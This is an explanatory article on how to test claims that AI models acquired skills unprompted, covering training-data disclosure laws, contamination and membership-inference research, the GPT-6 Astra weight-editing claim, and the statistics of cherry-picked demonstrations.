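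When a training dataset is fully open, anyone can count the relevant material in it. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 together with the pretraining data (about six trillion tokens), the post-training data and intermediate versions of the models. Outsiders can check whether the data contains relevant material or worked examples, which collections Ai2 chose, and what it trained the models to do after pretraining. Only the claim that no one predicted the skill needs other evidence. However, the claims that make the news are rarely about models this open.

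Developers also revise their documents. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed it six days later, partly to clarify which tests of the model's behaviour it had written after training. This can matter a great deal, because a test written after training can't have been in the training data. Anyone who relies on a system card should save a copy and note the date.

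Companies have been voluntarily disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. According to the researchers, only IBM published enough for outsiders to replicate its training data. The total score also covers subjects such as computing power and how people use the models, so a company with a high score may have published nothing about a particular skill.

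### The European Union's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, following a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and a developer must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summaries as meant to make training data more transparent so that people can exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Several of the template's gaps exist because it was not designed for tracing a skill to its source.

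The first gap is that older models have a transition period. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). No summary is due yet for the models discussed in the 2022 and 2023 claims about ChatGPT and PaLM.

A company that significantly modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, so a reader also needs the original model's summary. A developer that keeps training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A new skill could therefore appear in a product months before any summary covers the data behind it.

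The template also gives only a rough idea of quantity. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold range), or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the top box for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5. The 200 million tokens of Bengali in PaLM's training data would be at most 0.002 percent of a dataset that size, so adding or removing them would not change which box a developer ticks.

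Large developers were slow to file even this much. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI and Google for publishing only very brief descriptions of GPT-5's and Gemini 3's training data, in the models' cards. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It reviewed five summaries, mostly from small open developers, and passed all except Microsoft's, for its Phi model. It concluded that well-funded companies should be able to produce adequate summaries, since small teams had done so.

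More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries.

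By early December 2026 the Dublin group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, linked to 80 summaries and named 46 models that the group believed still lacked a required one. The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
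| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Anthropic had also filed a summary for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which the group had not yet graded. A developer whose summary is missing may still have disclosed information elsewhere. The tracker lists the summaries for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 as missing, although IBM had the best score in the Transparency Index. The grades also reflect how well a summary serves copyright holders and others with legal rights, so they are only a rough guide to whether a reader can use it to check a claim about a skill.

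### Testing a claim with the summaries

Suppose someone claims that GPT-6 Astra translates Bengali although OpenAI never trained it to. In its summary, OpenAI describes the training text as multilingual, with strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and other languages around the world. Bengali, if included, would be one of those other languages, but OpenAI doesn't name them. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't say which edition. The template asks for the most relevant domain names that the developer's crawlers visited, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

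These omissions are common. Of the 39 summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had found by 7 August, none listed the websites crawled, and most of those that mentioned Common Crawl left out the edition. Knowing the edition would be particularly useful here, because the archive is public and anyone could search that edition for Bengali translations.

In the summary, OpenAI writes that it uses specialised models to generate synthetic data for "domains, languages, tasks, or formats where specialized training data is comparatively scarce". A shortage of Bengali text or of examples of an obscure laboratory technique online therefore doesn't show that Astra trained on little of either, because OpenAI may have generated more. OpenAI doesn't specify the languages or tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Bengali was one of them. It adds that it worked with experienced professionals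 to create data representing "real-world knowledge work", again without listing the subjects.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is no more precise about quantities, but it could refute some claims. It states that the company's sources "deliberately include" a diverse range of languages, and gives Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of those with lower volumes. If a journalist reported that Opus 5 had taught itself Breton, this statement would show that Anthropic had deliberately included Breton in the training data. It would not show whether the data contained Breton sentences with English translations. Because the languages are only examples, a reader also cannot infer anything about Bengali from its absence.

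The same document mentions mathematical data and mathematics websites, which rules out any claim that the model learned mathematics without relevant material. It also mentions prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning but doesn't give their subjects, so readers can't tell from it whether any training stage targeted a particular skill.

Regulators are unlikely to fill these gaps. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether it used specific content. Readers therefore have to take the company's word for even a clear statement, such as the one about Breton.

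### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems released since the start of 2022, so on its face it covers the version of ChatGPT that Senator Murphy tweeted about, which the EU rule doesn't yet cover. Section 3111 of California's Civil Code requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, collection dates and the use of synthetic data. Developers may give sizes as ranges, and they don't have to disclose the datasets' full contents, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

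The first filings added little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups the data for all its systems into broad types, such as public data, data from partners and data from users, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Readers can't tell from it which data trained the 2023 version of ChatGPT and which trained GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described Anthropic's filing as similarly general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their filings on these two, so vague filings may become the norm.

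Comparing the two sets of documents can still be useful. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California filing dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra says crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The earlier date may refer to old pages from an archive. A reader who found only one of the documents would misjudge how precise such dates are.

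Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block the law. According to Popular AI, it argues that the state is forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, and that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and several researchers and organisations filed a brief supporting California. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that undisclosed training data can conceal, among other things, contamination of the tests used to judge a model.

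The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position. They had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Even if California wins, filings may not become more informative, because the statute requires only a high-level summary. It also sets no penalties, and the state would have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

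### Chess, a late disclosure

Developers sometimes disclose what was in their training data in a paper on another subject. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a piece of text instead of holding a conversation. Users found that if they gave it the moves of a chess game in standard notation, it would continue with a good next move. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1750 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player. It attempted an illegal move in 16 percent of the games.

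Readers could not use OpenAI's documents to check whether a model had picked up chess by itself from ordinary text. In the GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, the company had expressly declined to describe how it built the training dataset.

In December 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether a weaker model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. One of their tests used chess puzzles, so they described the chess data in the models' pretraining in an appendix. They wrote that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games recorded as sequences of moves, limited to games by players rated 1800 or higher.

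The disclosure refutes three of the five readings for GPT-4. The data contained relevant material, and it contained examples of the task, since a recorded game is a series of positions with the move that a strong player chose. Someone also included the games on purpose, since someone had to apply the minimum rating. Burns and colleagues did not give the number of games. The disclosure also does not show that a model merely copies, since most chess games soon reach positions that no recorded game contains.

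The appendix concerns GPT-4, however, and the model that surprised people was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI may well have used the same games for both, and a rating of 1750 would be unsurprising for a model that had imitated players rated 1800 and above. But this is an inference, and anyone who repeats it should say so. Acher also found that GPT-4, which he tested as a chat model, was less reliable at chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, even though GPT-4 is the model with the disclosed games. Having such games in the data therefore can't alone explain good play. The prompt format and the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot may both have mattered.

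Disclosures like this one are easy to miss because nothing in the paper's title suggests them. The best method is to search a developer's later papers for the name of the skill and the usual format of its examples, and to read the appendices, where researchers often describe the training data to explain why a test is fair. The Bengali translations in PaLM's training data also became known this way, a year after Pichai's speech.

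### Earlier models and open models

If you find nothing about the model's own training data, a report on an earlier model from the same developer may help. Developers often reuse data, but they also drop collections and change filters, so an earlier report can make it likely, but not certain, that a newer model saw particular material.

A model can also be connected to earlier ones through its training data. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model, but that OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data. If one of those models could already solve a certain kind of problem, Astra may have trained on its solutions. Anyone tracing the origin of one of Astra's skills should therefore check the documents for all three earlier models too.

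An open model such as Olmo 3 can also help check a claim that a closed model taught itself a skill. If Olmo 3 has the skill, researchers can search its training data for examples that might have produced it. Finding them would show that a model can acquire the skill from data that includes such examples, which makes the claim about the closed model less convincing. If Olmo 3 lacks the skill, the result is harder to interpret, because the closed model may simply be larger or better trained.

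Common Crawl provides a more direct link because OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 all draw on it. But each developer filters the archive differently, so finding a Bengali translation there doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra trained on it.

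## Estimating how much relevant material the model saw

If a developer has disclosed what share of its training data concerned a skill, a reader can estimate how much relevant material the model saw. Otherwise, researchers can sometimes search the data themselves or test the finished model for traces of particular texts. All of these methods can give badly wrong results, usually in predictable ways.

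### From a percentage to an amount

The basic calculation is:

exposure = share of the dataset × total tokens × number of passes through the data

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 0.13 percent for Chinese in LLaMA 2's pretraining data. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass, so it saw about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. That is 13 times as much text as PaLM saw in Bengali.

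The number of passes through each source matters because developers often repeat the sources they value and use only part of others. For the first LLaMA, Meta reported that Wikipedia made up 4.5 percent of training, with 2.45 passes through it. Since training covered 1.4 trillion tokens, it included 63 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which about 26 billion were distinct. Training made only 0.64 of a pass through the source code, so it left out about a third of the code Meta had collected. A percentage should be multiplied by the number of passes only if it describes the dataset rather than the training run. Meta's 4.5 percent describes the training run, so it already includes the repeats.

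A language's share of a dataset also depends on the unit of measurement. In the usual text encoding, a Bengali letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a dataset that is 3 percent Bengali by bytes is much less than 3 percent Bengali by letters.

A language that is missing from a published table may still be in the data. Meta's table for LLaMA 2 lists only languages that make up at least 0.005 percent of the training data, or 100 million tokens. Hindi is not listed, yet Wang and colleagues cite a score of 80.1 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, for a small version of LLaMA 2 translating from Hindi into English. ChatGPT scored 89.2. If the data had contained no Hindi, LLaMA 2 would have had to learn to read it from nothing. The table also classifies 8.38 percent of the data, or about 168 billion tokens, as "unknown", which Meta explained was partly computer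 code.

### Foreign text in "English" datasets

Around 2020, several research teams reported that models trained only on English could be adapted to other languages surprisingly well. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked whether the training data was only English. They ran a language-identification program over the lines of six widely used English datasets and found foreign text in all of them, from 300,000 tokens in one to 406 million in another. The makers of C4, the largest of the six, had used a classifier to remove non-English text, but about 0.22 percent of what remained was in other languages.

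Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested models trained on these datasets, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in about 50 languages. One task was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For each model, they calculated a rank correlation, which would be 1 if languages with more text in the training data always had higher scores, and 0 if there were no relationship. They also correlated the scores with each language's grammatical distance from English, where a negative number means the model did better on languages similar to English.

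| Model | Correlation of accuracy with amount of text | Correlation of accuracy with distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| BERT (large) | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| BERT (base) | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| T5 (base) | 0.13 | −0.27 |

For RoBERTa, the amount of text predicted performance much better than similarity to English did. For BERT the two were about equally good predictors, and for T5 the correlation with the amount of text was too small to distinguish from zero. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think a likely reason is how the models split text into tokens. BERT and T5 replace characters they have no token for with a placeholder, which happens constantly in some languages with non-Latin scripts. A page of placeholders counts towards the size of the dataset, but a model can't learn much of a language from it. When the researchers took account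 of script, the correlation for T5 rose to 0.31.

RoBERTa also labelled words more accurately than T5, although T5's dataset contained more foreign text in total. Foreign text made up a larger share of RoBERTa's dataset, at 0.78 percent. So the share may matter as well as the amount, perhaps because a model forgets some of a language when examples of it are far apart in training. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

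The researchers concluded that nobody should describe these models as handling languages absent from their training data. That conclusion is well supported, because the training data contained text in those languages. The evidence that this text caused the models' performance is weaker, because the researchers did not retrain any model without it. A model trained on English may also, for other reasons, do better on languages that have a lot of text on the web.

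Later findings suggest that very little text can have some effect. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis by Muennighoff and colleagues of models that could judge whether one sentence follows from another in languages their developers had not deliberately included. Thai made up only about 0.006 percent of the training data, but that was still roughly 20 million tokens.

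Arnett and colleagues trained a small model on Dutch alone and then on an equal mixture of Dutch and English. They tested it with pairs of sentences such as "The teacher gives a book to the boy" and "The teacher gives the boy a book", which mean the same thing but differ in grammar. People who have just heard one of these structures are more likely to use it. If a model has connected the grammar of the two languages, a Dutch sentence with one structure should make an English sentence with that structure more probable. This effect had grown measurably after 983,040 tokens of English, or roughly ten novels.

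However, a small shift in probabilities is much less than the ability to translate, and Dutch and English are closely related. The effect was also faintly present before the English training began. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the Dutch data contained some English, which would mean the model saw more English than they calculated.

Datasets have grown much larger since then. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, its training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and 0.006 percent of that would be at least 600 million. To keep the English in such a dataset below the amount that affected the Dutch model, a filter would have to let through less than one English token for every ten million tokens of text. Developers of the largest models now deliberately include many languages, so few people still claim that such a model trained only on English. The same arithmetic applies to chess games,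 knitting patterns or any other specialised material that someone assumes is too rare to matter.

### When the labels are wrong

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so published percentages depend on programs that label the text. When the material is rare, most of the text that even a very accurate program labels as that material can be something else. Suppose a dataset of 1 trillion tokens contains 200 million tokens of Welsh. A program correctly labels 90 percent of the Welsh, which is 180 million tokens, but also mislabels 0.1 percent of the other text as Welsh, which adds about 1 billion. About 85 percent of the text labeled Welsh is then something else, and the developer reports 1.18 billion tokens of Welsh, nearly six times the true amount.

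The remedy is to read a sample of what the program labelled and correct the figure:

corrected amount = labelled amount × share of labels that are right ÷ share of the real material that the program found

If 30 lines in a sample of 200 are Welsh, the first share is 15 percent and the corrected amount is about 197 million. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent, which would put the amount between about 130 and 260 million. The second share is harder to measure because the missing Welsh is spread thinly over everything the program labelled as something else.

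Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines from each of their datasets that a program had labelled as foreign. In C4, 4 of the 200 contained no foreign language. In a dataset of stories, 77 contained none. Of these, 55 were English, often dialogue in dialect, and 22 weren't in any language. A labelling program's error rate on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

OpenAI had the same problem with Whisper, its speech-recognition model. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the training data labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was actually English speech with English captions, which a program had mislabelled. The data labelled this way came to 9,000 hours, more than for French, Spanish or Russian, although fewer than a million people speak Welsh. Whisper translated Welsh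 badly, scoring only 13 BLEU, and the researchers found the mislabelling when they inspected the recordings.

Whisper's developers checked the Welsh data because the translation score was suspiciously low. If Whisper had translated Welsh well, the 9,000 hours of audio labeled as Welsh would have seemed to explain it, and perhaps nobody would have checked. A false label can therefore hide a real case of a model learning a lot from very little data. Comparing the amount of data in a language with the number of people who speak it is a quick way to catch the worst of these errors.

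An earlier OpenAI report, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), included a measurement of the training data alongside its claim. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text after removing non-English pages. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French and 11.5 when translating French into English, which the researchers called surprising given that filter. To confirm that the filter had worked, they ran a language detector over the data and found 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025 percent. They noted that the French datasets in earlier translation research were roughly 500 times larger. They also printed examples of English sentences with French translations from the training data.

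Readers could therefore judge for themselves whether the result was surprising. The 10-megabyte estimate may be too low, because several of the printed examples are short French phrases inside English pages, which a detector can easily miss. But others could check the report's claim, unlike what Pichai said about Bengali in a speech three years later.

### Searching the data directly

If the training data is public, anyone can search it for relevant material instead of relying on labels. Ordinary search programs are too slow for trillions of tokens. Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is faster because it uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the range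 it searches, then calculates the number of occurrences from their positions. Even in 5 trillion tokens, each search takes only about 43 halvings, so the program can return an exact count in a fraction of a second.

The main drawback is that the index takes up more storage than the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that is only 44 percent the size of the text. The researchers used this method on 83 terabytes of web pages and found that several standard tests for language models were heavily contaminated.

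OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data of Ai2's Olmo models, and displays the documents they came from. If Olmo answers a chemistry question with a 30-word sentence from a particular web page, OLMoTrace will probably find it. The tool gives priority to long and unusual passages because matches with common phrases such as "as a result of the" are uninformative. Its developers warn that a matching document isn't necessarily the cause of the answer.

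To check a claim about a skill, it's usually better to search the training data for text that examples of the task would contain than for the name of the skill. A page that contains the word "chess" may be about the musical, and most recorded games don't contain the word at all. A search for the opening moves "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" would find more of the relevant text. But many websites leave out the spaces after the move numbers, and some chess programs write the first move as "e2e4", so a count of zero means only that the exact string is missing. Before drawing any conclusion from it, one should try several formats and search for something the data certainly contains, to make sure the search works.

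Exact search also misses paraphrases and translations. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) further trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 on the questions and answers of well-known tests, translated into seven languages. A search of this added data for the original English questions would have found nothing. But when they tested the model in English, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 64 to 81 percent after training on the Spanish translation. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 42 to 95 percent after training on the French one.

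Not every language had this effect. The German version of MMLU raised the score by less than two points, and on a science test the Korean translation lowered it from 61 to 46 percent, possibly because the translations were poor. Yao and colleagues deliberately trained the models on the answers, so they showed that this can happen, but not how often it does. Still, a model may have seen the questions in another form even if an exact search finds no match.

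### Testing a model whose data is secret

The training data for most of the models that make the news isn't available to search. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text, which is called membership inference. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, assuming that it predicts text from its training data better. But a model predicts clichés and legal boilerplate very well whether or not it was trained on the document that contains them.

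In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested these attacks on openly available models with known training data. Most methods did barely better than guessing whether a model had seen a text. Earlier successes had often depended on comparing old texts that the model had seen with newer ones that it had not, so the methods could do well just by detecting differences in subject and vocabulary.

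Stronger methods exist, but they are expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it. In realistic conditions, given one text the model had seen and one it hadn't, the method ranked them correctly less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only a large company could train dozens of models comparable to GPT-6 Astra, and even then, 70 percent would be too unreliable for a verdict on a single document.

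Another approach is to give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage without access to web search, it has almost certainly seen that passage. Failure is much less informative, because the model may have been trained on a translation of the test. Yao and colleagues asked their models to continue MMLU questions with the exact answer choices. The original LLaMA 3 got 10 percent of the short word sequences right, and the model trained on the English test got 73 percent, but the model trained on the Spanish translation got only 2 percent.

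A related method checks whether a model finds a test's questions more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. Yao and colleagues tried it on 48 models they had deliberately contaminated, and it flagged only three. Even when the contamination was in English, it caught two of six models. The method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the user supplies, which many commercial services don't provide.

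Yao and colleagues propose making the test easier and checking whether the model's score rises. They replace the wrong answers to each question with the right answers to other questions. If the question asks for the capital of France, the choices might be Paris, photosynthesis, 1789 and the Treaty of Versailles. A model that understands the question should score higher on this version. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct will recognise all four and have trouble choosing between them. This method detected the translated contamination that the others had missed, and it needs only the model's answers. But it works only for multiple-choice tests, and it detects only memorised answers. A model that learned how to solve the problems by training on thousands of similar ones could still pass.

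These techniques can sometimes establish that a model saw a particular text, but they don't measure its exposure to a skill and can't rule out that it saw similar text.

### The Astra claim, where nothing can be counted

In November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that GPT-6 Astra can read and edit the weights of other neural networks, a technique they called weight-space programming. Weights are the internal numbers that make up most of a network's parameters. Engineers normally set them by training, and even specialists can rarely tell from a list of weights what a network does. Rikiya Takehi published the results on 2 November with Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

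In the most widely reported experiment, Astra edited a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model kept repeating itself when it answered mathematics questions, and 85 of its first 96 answers reached the length limit. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run the model up to 50 times. It changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. When Astra tried the same with another small model that rarely repeated itself, the score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The MIT team concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to a skill but can't necessarily create the skill.

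Writing a network from scratch is harder to explain as a repair. In a single reply and without tools, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of *Breakout*, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network scored 517 points.

Hindustan Times paraphrased Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved, as saying that these abilities likely emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

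Such experiments exist. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) mentions Tracr, a 2023 tool that converts short programs into the weights of a language model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a public leaderboard for tiny networks that add numbers, some with weights that people or coding agents set by hand. Astra almost certainly trained on some papers about how networks work inside, so it is implausible that it had no relevant material. But Barez's explanation requires that Astra trained on experiments close enough to the task, and that it would have lacked the skill without them. OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone count those experiments, and Goworek and colleagues write that few examples exist online.

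Outsiders can check whether Astra was reciting a network it had seen. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute invented two versions of *Breakout*, one mirrored and one upside down, and asked Astra for networks to play them. Its network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0 on these versions. The networks it wrote for them averaged 515 on both, close to the 517 that the MIT team reported for the normal game. This is strong evidence against recitation, but it doesn't rule out Barez's explanation, because a model may be able to apply a method from worked examples to a new problem, as a person can.

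The evidence that models depend on familiar material is better for reading weights than for writing them. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers and asked what they had been trained on. It recognised a classifier for CIFAR-10, a famous collection of photographs with ten categories, and correctly grouped the vehicles and the animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the categories, the model found the vehicle group in its new place but named the categories in their usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs. So it could detect real patterns in the numbers, but the names it gave them seem to have come from memory of well-known datasets. Ahmed tested a model other than Astra, mostly in single runs, and writes that his results do not refute the MIT team's.

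The skill is also narrower than the first reports suggested. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no simple rules to convert into weights. Its networks averaged 50 percent accuracy, while comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gives 82 percent. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several other models on 42 tasks. The best could read small networks and write simple working ones, but could not yet repair language models or recognise when an edit was impossible.

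Goworek and colleagues suspect that the skill came from post-training, because Astra splits text into tokens exactly as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 does, and a new base model often comes with a new way of splitting text. They think reinforcement learning on coding tasks could have taught Astra to plan a strategy and carry it out in many small steps. This fits their tests, in which models could write a good *Breakout* strategy as a program about a generation before they could write it as weights. They also suggest that the training data for newer models may have included more research on the inner workings of networks, or that developers may have trained the models on similar tasks. They call the skill a probable side effect, partly because the MIT team reported it before OpenAI did. The order of the reports is weak evidence, since a company can train a model for something without announcing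 it.

Barez's explanation is therefore a conjecture, just like the claim that the skill arose by itself. It is reasonable, given how often people have found relevant data after a developer or a journalist said there was none. But the Bengali claim was disproved by counting the Bengali in the training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can do a similar count for Astra. OpenAI could search Astra's training data for papers and code in which people set weights by hand, and check whether any post-training task asked for the same thing. If it found almost nothing, Barez would probably be wrong. If it found thousands of examples, the claim that Astra had no examples would be false, but OpenAI would still need to train a version of Astra without them to show that they were the reason Astra could write the networks.

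## Judging the demonstration

Outsiders can examine a demonstration even when they can't search the training data, as with GPT-6 Astra. Most claims about unexpected skills rest on a single striking demonstration, which is weak evidence because luck, a helpful prompt, a collaborator or a published answer can all produce one. A reader can first ask how many attempts people made and who chose the example, then what the prompt supplied, what tools or people helped, and whether the answer was already public. The last check is to test the model on new items, which takes the most work.

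### Attempts and selection

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row. It therefore has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
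|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 5 percent success rate on a task. If the model succeeds on a single attempt agreed on in advance, the reader should become about 95 percent confident that its success rate is 90 percent. If the presenter instead made 20 attempts and showed the best, the video would look the same, but the reader's confidence should rise only to about 61 percent. A model with the higher rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but a model with the lower rate would also do so 64 percent of the time.

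A demonstration can mislead even if nobody cherry-picks. If 1,000 people each try a task once, and the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will see it succeed. That person will probably post the result, while those who saw it fail probably won't post anything. The post may truthfully say that it worked the first time.

The same arithmetic applies to screenshots of failures. A model that gets a task right 95 percent of the time has the same 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, so one absurd answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

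The obvious question to ask a presenter is how many attempts they made, including attempts with reworded prompts or other versions of the model. Even with the answer, the true success rate may be very uncertain. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

Presenters also choose the task, and someone who knows a model well knows what it is good at. This matters most when the claim is much broader than the demonstration, as when a Google executive said PaLM could translate "all of Bengali". It is better for someone with no stake in the result to draw the items at random from a list before anyone sees the model's answers.

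### What the prompt supplied

In March 2024, soon after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a user reportedly claimed that the model had learned Circassian from examples in the prompt. Relatively little text exists online in Circassian, a language from the north-west Caucasus. The user reportedly withdrew the claim after finding that the model knew the language without the examples. The story comes from social media posts, not a published study, and its details are hard to confirm. But mistaking what a model already knows for something it has just learned is common and easy to do in good faith.

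The demonstration lacked a control, which here means the same test without the examples. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a set of translations after receiving several thousand sentence pairs. If it scores 0 without them, it probably learned a great deal from the pairs. If it scores 55 without them, they added only 5 points, and the model's knowledge of the language must have come from training. The first test alone can't distinguish these cases, because the score is 60 in both.

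Even a control can mislead if the model fails it for a reason other than lacking the skill. Without examples, a model may decline to translate an unfamiliar language or may answer in the wrong one. PaLM often answered in the wrong language with Bengali until Briakou and colleagues changed the labels in the prompt. So it is worth trying several phrasings before concluding that a model can't translate a language without examples.

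Two further tests help distinguish between what the model learned from the prompt and what it already knew. One is to pair each example sentence with the wrong translation. If the score barely changes, the model wasn't using the pairs to learn what the words mean, though they may have shown it which language to write in. The other is to look for correct words in the output that don't appear in the prompt. A model can sometimes work out a new form of a word it has just seen, or guess a loanword from Russian, but it can't work out an unrelated word for "hedgehog" from sentences that don't mention hedgehogs.

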